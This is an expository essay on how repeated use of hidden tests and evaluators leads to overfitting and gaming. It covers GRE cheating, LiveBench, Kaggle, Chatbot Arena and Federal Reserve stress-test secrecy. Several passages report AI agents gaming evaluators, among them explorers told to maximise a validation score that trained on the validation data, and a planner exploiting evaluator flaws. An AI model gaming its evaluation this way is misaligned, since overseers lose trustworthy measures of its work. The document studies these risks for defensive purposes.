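Exam companies have rotated secret questions for decades. The computerised version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to American graduate schools, was *adaptive*, meaning it chose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. Its maker, ETS, offered it almost every day, reusing some questions each time. "We don't have an infinite supply of questions," the president of ETS told the Los Angeles Times (1994).

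That year Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent 22 people to take the test and memorise questions. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan later paid ETS $150,000 and agreed not to do it again. According to *ETS and Test Cheating* by FairTest, a group that opposes standardised tests, Kaplan's people reproduced portions of 200 questions. The president of ETS later conceded in a deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given a subsequent candidate a substantial advantage.

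Makers of adaptive tests try to prevent this by limiting each question's *exposure*, the share of candidates who see it. When a question comes up too often, the testing program sometimes gives the next most suitable one instead. This protects much better against one candidate who memorises questions than against a team that shares them, and copies of a planner that pool what they learn are like such a team. Suppose each test draws 30 questions from a pool of 300, and the program uses the whole pool equally often. Each question then appears in a tenth of the tests, and two candidates share three questions on average, but 20 candidates together see 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, of the pool. In practice, candidates of similar ability share more questions than this, because the program gives them similar ones.

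ETS planned to add more pools and hundreds of questions, The Daily Pennsylvanian (1995) reported. This was expensive. An opinion article in Education Week (1995) said thousands of questions were needed, whereas two or three new versions of a fixed test required fewer than 500 a year.

The larger pools did not stop candidates in Asia from memorising questions and posting them on websites in Chinese and Korean. The Dartmouth (2002) reported that average scores rose by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* reports that ETS compared score changes in 40 countries and found significant rises only in the places it linked to the websites. ETS went back to a paper test in those places.

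It later planned to use each question only once and to start the test at the same moment worldwide, according to Times Higher Education's *Cheats force rejig of US test*. But GRE officials held back the new format because they couldn't guarantee that all candidates would have access to it, Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reported.

### Benchmarks with new questions every month

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark for language models that takes many of its questions from recent competitions, news articles and research papers. Each update replaces about a sixth of its 1,000 questions, so the whole set turns over in about six months. The maintainers mainly replace the oldest and the easiest tasks, and keep the new questions private for a month.

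So about five sixths of the questions are public at any time. If a developer trains on those and gains 12 points on them, the overall score rises by 10. Scoring the private sixth separately would reveal the gap between public and private performance, but the private score is much less precise because it covers only about 170 questions.

After each of the first two updates, the models' ranking had a correlation above 0.997 with the previous ranking, and White and colleagues conclude that the rankings are consistent. However, the first update added 90 questions and the second replaced 132, so successive versions shared most of their questions and would have produced similar rankings anyway. The rankings would also stay stable if every developer had gained the same advantage.

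New questions are often of the same types as the old ones. One LiveBench task, for example, asks models to correct typing errors inserted into recent research abstracts. A developer can't train on next month's abstracts but can insert errors into millions of others and train on those. This training is useful if the benchmark covers what users need but narrow otherwise.

LiveBench keeps its costs down by generating many questions automatically and limiting the leaderboard to 50 models. Running about 200 questions a month on those models produces up to 10,000 answers. Adding new kinds of task is slower. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large collection of language-model benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers published hundreds every year.

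### When to retire a set of cases

A query budget leads directly to a retirement rule. The company decides on the largest margin of error r it can accept, and then solves the earlier formula for the number of verdicts:

T = (2nr² − ln(1/β)) / ln 2 − 1.

With n = 10,000 cases and a risk β of 5%, the company must retire the cases after 66 verdicts for a margin of 5 points, after 20 for 3 points and after 6 for 2 points. If the company closes the evaluator at the first acceptance, as described earlier, the limit for a 2-point margin rises to 200 verdicts.

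*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) introduces software that applies such a rule. The software calculates how many test cases a team needs, counts the verdicts, and alerts the team when it must supply a new set. For 32 verdicts with 99.99% reliability, the team needs 6,279 labelled cases for a margin of 5 points and about 157,000 for 1 point. A fresh set for every verdict would take about 81,000 cases in total for the 5-point margin, 13 times as many as one reused set.

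Renggli and colleagues assume that each label takes two seconds. At that rate, one person could label the 6,279 cases in three and a half hours and the 157,000 in about 11 working days. The team needs fewer labels when a new model gives nearly the same answers as the old one. If the two models differ on at most 10% of cases, the team has to label only the cases where they differ, about 2,200 per new model for a margin of 1 point.

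The grid company's simulator scores its own cases, so a new set takes only computing time, and the company can make one for every schedule. But if the company builds the cases from the records of 30 winters, each new set reuses those winters, and the records grow by only one winter a year.

The company also has to divide its tolerance for error among the sets. If it uses twelve sets a year and each has a 5% chance of exceeding its margin, the chance that at least one exceeds it can reach 46% when the failures are independent. Reducing the risk to 0.4% per set keeps the yearly total at 5%. For 66 verdicts, this widens the margin only from 5.0 to 5.1 points.

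Some cases are too expensive to use just once. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, faces this problem with software that marks possible abnormalities in medical scans. In its guidance it encourages companies to test each new version on new patients' scans. If a company wants to reuse scans, the FDA recommends that it

- draw the test cases at random from a database that grows over time,
- set a small, fixed limit on how often it uses each case,
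- retire scans from outdated equipment,
- keep the developers away from the data and all but the summary results, and
- log every use, with the conditions and results of the test.

The FDA also asks for separate results on the reused scans and the new ones. A higher score on the reused scans suggests the developers have tuned the software to them. The grid company could make the same comparison, though a small set of new cases might not reveal slight overfitting.

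Renggli and colleagues suggest giving retired cases to the developer as practice material. But 10,000 published cases can reveal every gap in their source at once, including the missing April ice. So the company should search the cases for gaps before releasing them, and add whatever is missing to the next set.

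## How much repeated use has misled hidden tests in practice

Machine learning researchers have reused some tests for a decade, with thousands of submissions, and most of the scores held up well against results on fresh data. In theory, that much reuse could have made the scores meaningless. On a test of 10,000 cases, releasing 200 scores rounded to 0.01 leaves a margin of error of 22 points. Deliberate attacks on leaderboards with several criteria, however, have produced false winners in most trials.

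### Two image tests rebuilt from scratch

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs. By 2019, developers of image classifiers had been tuning models on the same test images from these collections for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took the images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran a wide range of old and new models on the new test sets.

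Every model did worse on the new tests, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The rankings hardly changed, and models that had scored higher on the old tests tended to lose less. On CIFAR-10, the best model's lead over the weakest grew from 12.8 points on the old test to 22.4 on the new one. On ImageNet, the best model's lead over AlexNet, a much older network, grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points. Overfitting should have produced the opposite pattern, with the newest models losing the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from.

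Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They tested this with three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in what share of paid workers had agreed that an image showed its category. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test when average agreement was 73%, and 2.1 points higher when it was 93%. All the images had correct labels, so a small difference in how they were selected moved the scores by about 14 points. If the grid company replaces its cases and the planner's score falls, the cause may be harder cases rather than overfitting. The company can check by scoring a schedule made before the evaluator existed on both sets of cases.

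The study doesn't rule out all overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the rankings intact. A harder test could also hide mild overfitting by the newest models, because it widens the gaps between models' scores. If it doubled every model's error rate, for example, a one-point gap on the old test would become a two-point gap on the new one.

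### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid this problem because Kaggle usually splits each test at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition and their private scores only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

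The largest competition examined in detail had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test cases, and its public and true scores were almost equal. The counting argument would have allowed a gap of 22 points between them even if each answer had revealed only one bit. In the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, the typical gap among the top tenth of submissions was at most about one point, and in one of the four the private scores were higher. Statistical tests found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred.

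Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger average gaps. One wasn't split properly at random, and three had a public or private part with only 90 to 209 cases. The fifth had about 4,000 cases, but they were brain recordings from just seven people, much as the grid company's 10,000 cases may come from 30 winters. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test cases.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores usually rise together, with large gaps in some competitions. Individual teams can still mislead themselves. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics competition with nearly 2,000 participants, in which the team ranked first publicly came eighth in the private ranking. The team had said it was adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

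Kaggle limits how often competitors can resubmit and, to some extent, the precision of the scores, as Blum and Hardt note. Roelofs and colleagues question whether such limits on test reuse make results more reliable, but the Kaggle competitions they studied can't settle this because the limits were already in place.

### Tuning directly on the test

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured what happens when developers break the textbook rule against tuning on test data. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. In each run, the researchers trained a model once with each of 30 random combinations of settings, then picked the best combination twice, once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its score on the test set. They did 30 runs for each of 40 pairings of a model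 with a benchmark, training 36,000 models in total.

Choosing settings by their test scores raised the test score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller test in which models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The gain was about half the normal variation between runs on CIFAR-10 and about equal to it on MRPC. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, tuning on the test gained nothing, almost always because tuning without it had picked the same settings. Settings chosen either way did equally well on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, so the small advantage was specific to the original test cases.

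When every model was tuned on the test, the rankings stayed almost the same. Two neighboring models swapped places on each of two benchmarks, and the best model never changed. But a developer who tunes on the test while others don't can win unfairly. On MRPC, DeBERTa led RoBERTa by 86.2% to 86.0% when the researchers tuned both on validation data. Tuning RoBERTa on the test instead raised its score to 87.1%, which would have put it ahead.

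Random search is a weak way to exploit a test because it doesn't use earlier answers to choose the next attempt. It is like the planner that draws up all its schedules beforehand, rather than the one that moves one job at a time. Fregonara and colleagues also measured one search at a time, whereas many developers may tune on the same benchmark over the years.

### Agents that improve themselves

In the 200-round experiment by Sun and colleagues, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. An evaluator with a fixed set of cases decided which change to keep, and the search was adaptive because the model used those decisions to propose the next changes. The researchers then checked every accepted change on 50,000 other examples and counted it as false if it did not improve the program's performance there.

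The table compares the REUSE procedure with an evaluator that keeps the highest-scoring change in each round if it beats the current program. The last column shows how much the evaluator's own cases overstated the final gain.

| Acceptance rule | Cases | False acceptances | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 2,000 | 19% | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Highest score | 10,000 | 17% | 7.19 points | 0.15 points |
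| REUSE | 2,000 | 0% | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 0% | 7.19 points | 0.06 points |

Nearly a fifth of the simple rule's acceptances were false, but its final score was only slightly too high. The wrongly accepted changes can't have done much lasting harm, because the resulting programs were as good as those that REUSE produced. A program that improves itself can recover from a bad change in a later round. The grid company can't rely on this, because it puts each accepted schedule into operation. It should therefore pay more attention to the share of false acceptances than to the average overstatement.

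REUSE gave the model only its decisions, and the model still found equally large improvements. However, caution can limit improvement when an evaluator has few cases. A standard correction that divided the permitted error equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also avoided false acceptances, but with 2,000 cases its programs gained only 2.35 points.

### One-bit feedback for research agents

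In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu studied agents that do machine learning research. An agent based on Claude Opus, which they call the explorer, repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and submitted it for a score on hidden validation data. The eight datasets included census records, gene expression, images and language. Over up to several hundred rounds, the validation scores stayed close to the scores on a separate holdout set that the explorer never queried.

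Bertran and colleagues then replaced the scores with one-bit feedback, a yes or no on whether a model beat the best one so far. With this feedback, the explorer did as well as before or slightly better on the holdout data of all eight datasets. They suggest that the explorer mostly chose between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to detect with one bit.

This one-bit version of the Ladder doesn't release a rounded score, as the original does, and it needs no minimum step. Instead, it stops after T queries or K improvements, both fixed in advance. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. When the j-th improvement arrives, the other j − 1 must have occurred somewhere among at most T − 1 queries, so the number of possible transcripts is at most

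N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1).

The counting argument for bare verdicts then applies. For n validation cases, the measured and true scores of the j-th improvement differ by at most

√( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n) ),

where δ_j is the share of the permitted risk assigned to that improvement. With 50 queries, seven improvements, 5,000 cases and a total risk of 5%, the margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. A sharper inequality for answers that are simply right or wrong reduced the margins in the experiment to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and holdout scores were between 0 and 1.9 points.

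For the grid company's 10,000 cases, with 200 queries and five improvements, the first formula gives 1.6 points for the first improvement and 3.4 for the fifth. The cap would also stop the planner that moves one job at a time, because that planner would need about 50 improvements to put all 100 jobs on their higher-scoring dates.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues also tested whether the explorer's strategies were simple. A second agent read the explorer's records and described the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then trained a model using only this description and the training data. If its model did as well as the explorer's, the description contained everything useful that the explorer had learned from the validation scores.

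The fresh agents came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, for 38 of the 41 improvements tested. In a separate test, a strategy for training a language model still worked when its description was compressed to 16 tokens, even though about 30 of its choices differed from the defaults. Performance collapsed at eight tokens, when the description left out several important settings, such as the batch size.

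The 5% criterion is easy to meet on some tasks. On SST-2, which involves classifying sentences as positive or negative, fresh agents with no description scored 91.1%. The explorer with one-bit feedback reached about 94%, so an empty description would also have come within 5% of its score. The gene-expression task is a better test because agents without a description scored 62%, compared with about 75% for the explorer.

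The mathematical guarantee for 32 tokens is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a description could carry about 530 bits, which gives a margin of 14 points on 10,000 cases. Bertran and colleagues point out that far fewer descriptions are sensible, but nobody yet knows how to count them properly. The guarantee also covers only the fresh agent's model, not the explorer's. If the validation data was in the language model's original training data, that information would bypass the 32-token limit.

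### Agents told to maximise the score at all costs

To see whether the method could detect overfitting, the researchers gave explorers the validation data itself and told them their only objective was to maximise the validation score. On several tasks they also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set (from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10) or by adding wrong labels.

The explorers learned to train on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Fresh agents given descriptions of up to 128 tokens could not reproduce these gains. Bertran and colleagues treated a shortfall of more than 5% by the fresh agents as a warning of overfitting. This test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

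The grid company could use the same check by giving a fresh planner a short description of the strategy behind a schedule and asking it to recreate the schedule's score. If the original planner had fitted 100 separate dates to the hidden cases, a short description would lose most of that information. But the check would miss systematic flaws in the evaluator, because a short description can convey how to exploit them. Any planner that follows the instruction "Put risky jobs in April" will get the same undeserved score.

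The experiment also leaves out the situation closest to the company's, so it is still unknown how much an agent would overfit if it were told to maximise the score but could only query the validation data. The explorers told to maximise the score could see that data, while those that could only query it had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

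Developers of commercial models have a strong reason to optimise for a leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Users bring new questions every day, so developers can't simply memorise the test. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Cohere and several universities, describes another way to get a high score. Developers could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images.

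Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models as a test. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

The platform's operator disputes the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. By LMArena's analysis, 50 private tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. LMArena also says that the identical copies' scores differed only within their margins of error, every developer could test variants, and its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

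A developer who publishes the best of many scores exploits chance differences, so the overlapping margins of error don't answer the objection. The copies' scores had margins of roughly ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes per variant reduce this inflation, which helps explain LMArena's lower estimate. New votes after release give the chosen model a fresh score, provided the developer releases the same model it tested.

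The model Meta released was different from the one it entered on the platform now called Arena. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the platform said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was customised for human preference. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the platform still lets developers test several variants privately, but marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Its April 2026 policy also requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release.

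Fresh votes don't correct for a model that has learned what Arena's users like. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes, but the training still taught the model to suit one kind of evaluator.

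### Explanations that depend on how people search

One explanation for the lack of overfitting is that developers submit similar models. If two models get different results on a share d of n cases, the chance error in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of at most √(d/n). On 10,000 cases, that is at most 0.3 percentage points if the models differ on 10% of cases and 0.7 if they differ on half. Recht and colleagues found that the image classifiers they tested shared many mistakes on CIFAR-10. The grid company would get much less protection from similarity, because a planner that searches hard against the evaluator can submit schedules that fail in different situations.

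Simplicity would also fail to protect the hidden test. Human researchers and the agents in neutral experiments mostly choose among well-known methods, which they can describe in a few words. But a schedule that assigns one of 365 dates to each of 100 jobs can take about 850 bits to describe, and a planner has no reason to prefer simpler schedules unless the company requires them.

Researchers may also have avoided overfitting by using the tests with restraint. Recht and colleagues suggest that the research community behaves somewhat like a Ladder, because people build mainly on clear improvements and ignore small differences. Automated planners can submit thousands of schedules overnight and follow up every small difference, so the company can't expect the same restraint from them and has to impose a query budget.

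Another explanation is that an attacker who guesses labels learns less from each score when there are 1,000 categories, as in ImageNet, than when there are two. This doesn't help an evaluator that only accepts or rejects.

Large tests protect against chance errors however hard the planner searches, as long as the company also limits its queries. For 200 verdicts, the margin of error falls from 8.4 points on 10,000 independent cases to 1.7 on 249,000, the size of the largest Kaggle competition's public test. Even ordinary optimisation can go wrong when only about three configurations are known, as in Gallego's loop, where 30% of the faster programs lost their gain on the hidden configuration.

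## The price of secrecy and the case for publishing the evaluator

A company that hides its evaluator from planners usually hides it from everyone else too. Outside engineers can't look for mistakes in the evaluator, and a developer whose schedule it rejects can't show that the verdict was wrong. If the company bought the evaluator from a firm that also works for some of the developers, their competitors have only that firm's word that it treats them fairly.

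### Mistakes that outsiders cannot find

Secret tests can contain many mistakes. Most mathematicians couldn't have reported the errors that Epoch AI later corrected in FrontierMath, because they couldn't see the problems. Kupiec makes a similar complaint in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* about the models that US and European regulators use to test banks. Because the regulators keep the details confidential, others can't easily verify the models' accuracy. Using data from the 2008 financial crisis, Kupiec argues that inaccurate secret models could lead to a costly misuse of banks' resources.

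If the grid company published a description of its cases, an engineer at another utility might notice that none of them has ice in April. But a planner could read the same description, so publication helps only if somebody reports the gap and the company fills it before a planner exploits it. The company should therefore publish the description and wait for comments before it accepts the first query.

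### A legal duty to give reasons

US law already limits how secretive a lender can be when it turns people down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. It has to name the main factors, such as a short employment history or high debts relative to income. The applicant can then correct an error, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, and may find signs of discrimination.

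The law doesn't require lenders to publish their formulas, and the official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons for a refusal is unlikely to help the applicant. Four reasons from a list of 24 carry about 13 bits of information, so one applicant learns little about the formula, but someone who collected thousands of refusals could learn much more.

The act doesn't cover maintenance schedules, but the grid company could offer an appeal. A developer who disputes a rejection would send calculations showing that the schedule is safe, and an engineer with access to the cases would check them. If the engineer answers only "upheld" or "overturned", each appeal adds one bit to the transcript. The company would also learn about errors in its evaluator. It would have to limit appeals so that developers don't contest every rejection.

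### Evaluators that sell training data

Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models on SEAL, a set of leaderboards with secret questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that OpenAI and Cohere were Scale AI's customers while it evaluated their models. Such a company has a financial reason to choose questions that suit its clients. Even if it acts in good faith, the experts who judge test answers may also have written training answers, and they may prefer models that learned from them.

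Bansal and Maini simulated the second problem with two imaginary companies. GPT-4o played the experts at one company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played those at the other. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude judged their answers.

| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
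|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude | 39.1% | 60.9% |

On a rating scale like Chatbot Arena's, the GPT-4o-trained model was 7 points ahead with GPT-4o as the judge and 81 points behind with Claude.

The choice of judge clearly mattered, but the experiment can't show which judge was biased. If the two models were equally good, only Claude favoured the model trained on its own answers. If the Claude-trained model was better by the margin Claude reported, only GPT-4o favoured its own. Judges with no connection to either set of answers could have helped settle this. Bansal and Maini say they don't see the effect in SEAL's actual rankings.

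One proposal is that evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties to developers, and that separate organisations handle training and evaluation. Such a statement reveals nothing about the test cases, so even the most secretive evaluator can publish one safely.

### When hiding a criterion helps

A secret random draw can encourage a developer to prepare for more hazards, but it can also discourage preparation altogether. Edward Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, explains this with police and speeding drivers. If drivers know which roads the police are watching, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they weigh the benefit of speeding against the average risk of a fine. They slow down everywhere if police are numerous or fines are high. Otherwise they speed everywhere, and the police would prevent more speeding by announcing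 where they are.

Suppose the grid company can test 5 of 20 kinds of hazard, and a developer loses $100,000 for each tested hazard that its schedule can't handle. With a secret draw, ignoring a hazard costs the developer $25,000 on average. The result depends on the cost of preparing for a hazard:

| Cost of preparing for one hazard | Hazards prepared for, secret draw | Hazards prepared for, announced test |
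|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20 | 5 |
| $40,000 | 0 | 5 |

Lazear concludes that teachers should announce what is on the test when students find learning hard, and keep it vague when they learn easily. A more capable planner can prepare for each hazard more cheaply, so this argument for secrecy gets stronger as planners improve. The company could also double the penalty, which would make the secret draw work even at a cost of $40,000.

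In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer consider hiding the weights of the criteria. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between making schedules cheap and making them reliable. If the company announces equal weights and the developer finds cost slightly easier to improve, the developer will put all ten units into cost. The company could instead announce that one criterion has a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, without saying which. Putting all ten units into cost would then score 9 or 1, while putting five into each would score 5 either way. The averages are equal, so a developer who dislikes risk will divide the effort.

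Hiding the weights makes the developer balance the two criteria only if the developer dislikes risk and does not find one criterion much easier than the other. The company may also have to pay the developer more for bearing the risk. A planner trained to maximise its average score is risk-neutral, so hidden weights would not make it balance the criteria. If the evaluator uses a pass mark, the result also depends on where the mark is set. At 4, the balanced schedule always passes and the one-sided schedule passes half the time, but at 6 the balanced schedule never passes.

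*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that secrecy can make an evaluator less accurate when its rule already allows for some gaming. For example, a lender wants to accept everyone with a true score of at least 50, and applicants can, with some effort, raise the score the lender sees by up to 2 points. The lender therefore sets its cutoff at 52. If applicants know the cutoff, those with true scores between 50 and 52 raise their scores just enough to pass, and nobody below 50 can, so the lender makes no mistakes. If the cutoff is secret, an applicant with a true score of 50.5 may guess that it is 51, raise the score to 51 and fail. Another with the same true score may guess 55 and not try.

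Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in error the *price of opacity* and give a sufficient condition for it to be positive. An example shows the basic reasoning. Suppose the lender is wrong about 5% of applicants when its rule is public, and keeping the same rule secret changes the verdict for 12%. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can correct mistakes, so at least 7 must create new ones, and the error rate rises to at least 7%. Secrecy therefore always increases error when the share of verdicts it changes is more than twice the original error rate.

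The case for publishing the rule is weaker for the grid company than for the lender in this example. The lender knows exactly how applicants will respond to a public rule, but the grid company can't predict a planner's response nearly as well, because the planner may find schedules that no engineer has considered.

Secrecy can also be unfair, because some people learn the hidden rule more easily than others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier work on applicants who see only the results of people similar to themselves, a limit that can lead to unfair differences between groups. Similarly, a developer with years of verdicts from the grid company has an advantage over a newcomer. Publishing the requirements would reduce that advantage.

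### Should a regulator reveal its models?

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests large banks with models that project their losses and income in a hypothetical severe recession. The result helps determine how much capital (roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) each bank must hold. A bank must hold more capital if the models project a larger fall in its capital, so banks benefit when the models project small losses.

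*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) compares the dangers of revealing a regulator's models with those of keeping them secret. Banks will game the models if the regulator reveals them, but secrecy may lead banks to avoid investments that would benefit society because they fear failing the test.

For example, suppose a bank could gain 3 from lending to small businesses, and failing the test would cost it 10. If it doesn't know the models and thinks there is a 50% chance the loans will make it fail, it expects to lose 2 and doesn't lend. If it knows the models, it lends whenever the loans won't make it fail, even if the models understate their risk.

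The regulator could instead keep its models secret and make the test easier. If the chance of failing drops to 20%, the bank expects to gain 1, so it lends. But an easier test also passes more harmful loans. Leitner and Williams find that revealing some information may still be best, for instance if banks have a high appetite for risk or capital shortfalls are not very costly. An earlier version, Leitner and Williams (2017), showed that full secrecy is not the best policy if the regulator can choose the passing standard but is sufficiently uncertain about the banks.

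The grid company faces a similar problem. A planner trying to avoid rejection may keep postponing the repair of an important line, because a plan that takes the line out of service might fail some unknown case. Meanwhile, the line ages and becomes more likely to break down.

### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The Federal Reserve used to describe the structure and key variables of its models and give loss rates for some hypothetical loan portfolios, but it didn't publish the full models. In December 2024 it announced plans to be more open. Banking groups sued over the secrecy the same month, and Hintze (2026) credits the lawsuit with prompting the proposals that followed. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the equations, variables and parameters of every model. It also proposed to invite public comments each year on the recession scenarios and any major changes to the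 models.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives several reasons for publishing the models. Publication lets academics and banks find faults in the models and helps investors interpret the results. Banks that can predict their capital requirements can also plan better and may lend more. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, argued in the Federal Reserve (2025) announcement that regulators should not set capital requirements out of public view.

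Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the models understate. Banks may also buy temporary loss protection that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. If many of them crowd into the same favourably treated assets, the financial system becomes more fragile. Barr adds that once the Federal Reserve has published the models, it can't make them secret again unless it changes them substantially.

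He also expects public comments to weaken the test, because banks will object to models that overstate their losses but not to those that understate them. The same could happen to the grid company. Suppose its evaluator has ten flaws that cause wrong rejections and ten that cause wrong acceptances. If developers report only the first ten and the company repairs them, the remaining ten all favour developers. The company would also need comments from people who suffer when a bad schedule passes, such as hospital managers.

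The two sides also disagree about the new models. Barr calculates that the changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test, which would have lowered capital requirements. The Federal Reserve said changes to its income model would largely offset this. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the income model will rely on estimates from the banks, which benefit from making them optimistic.

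Under the proposal, the Federal Reserve would guard against gaming by testing each bank's balance sheet as it stood on September 30, before the scenarios are published, instead of on December 31. A bank then can't rearrange its assets to suit scenarios it hasn't seen, though the test uses balance sheets that are three months older. The grid company gets the same protection when it draws its cases after receiving the finished schedule. For banks with large trading businesses, the test also includes a sudden market shock, and the Federal Reserve could measure their trading positions on any date in a full year instead of a five-month period.

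These safeguards do less to protect the models, which banks can study for years. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its analysis that disclosure could make it easier for banks to minimise their capital requirements, but concludes that the benefits justify the drawbacks. Barr objects that the Federal Reserve did not try to estimate how much capital would fall because of gaming.

Public comments also slow changes to the models. To show how a stale model becomes less useful, the Federal Reserve's analysis cites a study of the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies the US government took over in 2008. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to keep banks' existing capital requirements until 2027, when it could use models that incorporated public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called this the stagnation he had warned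 about.

The board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr again voted no. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* describes the rules as largely similar to the 2025 proposals. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total. Nobody knows how much gaming the published models will cause, because the Federal Reserve hasn't yet used them to set any bank's requirement.

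*Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes* describes a speech in which Barr had proposed a different solution: to stop using the test to set binding capital requirements. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official quoted by 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, similarly wants supervisors to use stress tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then have less to gain from gaming the test. The grid company can't do the same with its main evaluator, because it needs a verdict before it carries out a schedule. But it could run a second, secret evaluator and use the results only to prompt questions from its engineers.

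### Public design with private cases

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose that the owner of a test keep its *content* private, meaning the questions, answers and scoring rules. The owner would publish the *design*, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

The SAT, an American college admissions test, already works roughly like this. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST tests face recognition software on secret images, publishes its methods and detailed results, and lets any company take part. Its reports also analyse errors and differences between demographic groups, and outsiders couldn't investigate these without the images.

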